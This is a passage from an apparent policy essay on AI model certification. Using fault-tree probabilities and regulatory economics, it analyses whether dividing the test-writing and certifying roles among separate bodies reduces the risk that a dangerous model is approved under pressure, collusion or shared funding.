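Involving more bodies makes it harder to know whom to blame. If a certified model helps someone carry out an attack, the test's author can say that the certifier ignored warning signs, and the certifier can say that it applied the test correctly. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, and they cite evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. But putting a lead auditor in charge of the test as well would recombine the roles. A better arrangement would be for the author to sign a statement of what the test can detect and for the certifier to sign the result. An investigator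 could then rerun the test to see which statement was wrong.

Each handover also takes time. NIST's queue shows that one understaffed body can delay every product, and Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's models at about two months. But most of the work of writing and validating a test can happen before a particular model arrives, so only the testing, scoring and certification would hold up a release.

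Whether dividing the roles is worth these drawbacks depends on how much harm a wrong certificate could do and how many models will take the test. The case for division is strongest when many dangerous models will take the same test, because one careful validation serves them all and a mistake could do great harm, and weakest when one harmless product will take the test once.

### When two bodies are worse than one

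Suppose a dangerous model comes up for approval, and each body involved has an independent 20 per cent chance of yielding to pressure. The body that writes the test yields by making it too easy, and the certifier yields by passing a model that failed.

If the model gets through only when both bodies yield, the probability that it gets through is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent. If it gets through when at least one body yields, both must hold firm to stop it, so the probability that it gets through is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36, or 36 per cent. Engineers mark the first case as an "AND" gate and the second as an "OR" gate in fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones.

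If one body writes the test and another certifies the model, a model that should fail can pass either because the test is too easy or because the certifier is too lenient. If each body has a 20 per cent chance of yielding to pressure, a single body doing both jobs would pass such a model 20 per cent of the time, assuming that it either yields on both jobs or holds firm on both. Two bodies that yield independently would pass it 36 per cent of the time. Dividing the roles therefore increases the risk unless it also makes each body harder to sway. Each body's chance of yielding would have to fall below about 10.6 per cent for the division to reduce the risk. Supporters of division can reasonably expect some fall, but nobody has measured it.

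Division works better when other bodies can reject a bad test or overturn a bad decision. The table shows the results if these bodies also have a 20 per cent chance of yielding, and otherwise catch every fault:

| Arrangement | What lets the dangerous model through | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One body writes the test and certifies | That body yields | 20% |
| Separate author and certifier | Either yields | 36% |
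| The same, with a validator who can reject the test | Author and validator both yield, or the certifier yields | 23% |
| The same, with a reviewer who checks every certificate | Author and validator both yield, or certifier and reviewer both yield | 8% |
| Two bodies each write their own test, and the model must pass both | Both yield | 4% |

The third and fourth arrangements resemble parts of Kalkar and colleagues' plan, but the plan's oversight body would review only some evaluations. If the reviewer checked one certificate in five, the fourth figure would rise from 8 to about 20 per cent, no better than with a single body. The threat of a check may have more effect than this calculation allows, as it may have had on Gujarat's auditors.

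The safest arrangement in the table duplicates the roles instead of dividing them, so that a weakness in one body's test does not decide the result. This would require two complete evaluations, and more safe models would fail. If each body wrongly failed 10 per cent of safe models, and their errors were independent, 19 per cent would fail at least one test. That may be acceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but not for a school tutor.

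The same two bodies would form an OR gate if the developer needed approval from only one and could try both. This limits the claim that having more regulators prevents capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. *Corporations and Regulators* (2013) argues that spreading control among more regulators makes them more expensive to capture. *Both eyes open* (2023) suggests, without modelling it, that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the private regulators in a large market. Both points hold if the company needs several regulators to agree. But if it needs only one of five certifiers, and each has a 20 per cent chance of yielding, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding one that will. Random assignment, which Jackson and colleagues list as a topic for research, would stop a developer from trying each certifier in turn.

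### If both bodies depend on the same funder

The figures so far assume that each body yields independently. Two bodies that rely on the same funder may yield together. Suppose that in 10 per cent of cases the funder wants a dangerous model to pass, and both bodies give in. The effect depends on whether this pressure replaces some of the other pressure on them or adds to it:

| Funding | Both must yield | Either is enough |
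|---|---|---|
| Separate funders, independent decisions | 4% | 36% |
| Shared funder; each body still yields 20% of the time overall | 11% | 29% |
| Shared funder; each body also yields 20% of the time in the other cases | 14% | 42% |
| The bodies always yield together, 20% of the time | 20% | 20% |

Shared funding weakens a double check most. If the two bodies always give in to pressure together, the second adds nothing. In the right-hand column's arrangement, the danger can fall when the bodies give in together, because their failures then affect the same models instead of different ones. But a funder that puts extra pressure on both bodies, as in the third row, makes either arrangement more dangerous.

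The pooled fund would make many bodies depend on the same source of money. This would be much safer than having them all depend on one developer, because the fund's administrator should not care whether a particular model passes. But companies could still lobby together for lower fees or a smaller budget, which would affect every evaluator at once. Paying validators and reviewers from a different source, such as general taxation, would keep at least part of the double check independent.

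### Regulators who might take a bribe

Economists have studied a more serious version of the problem, in which regulators knowingly trade favours with the firm they supervise. To prevent this, a government has to make honesty worth at least as much to the regulator as the firm's secret offer. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and sources of information among several regulators can reduce each one's freedom to abuse its position. Competition between the regulators also makes collusion easier to prevent and leaves society better off.

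The result depends on the kind of secret deal the regulators propose. Laffont and Martimort assume "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. In AI, a safe offer might be a lenient review on terms that any developer would accept, whether or not its model was dangerous. The result may not hold if a certifier makes a riskier offer that only a developer with something to hide would accept.

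This theory supports dividing information and powers among bodies that a developer might try to influence. It gives less support for separating test authors from certifiers, because an author can overrate its own test without any secret deal.

Dividing the roles has a cost even in theory. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compares one regulator with two that act in turn, under a government with limited ability to commit itself in advance. With two regulators, the firm gains less from knowing more about its business than they do, but the economy also uses its resources less efficiently. Similarly, two AI evaluation bodies with separate demands might leave a developer less room to exploit what only it knows, but they might also delay or block useful models that a single body would rightly have approved.
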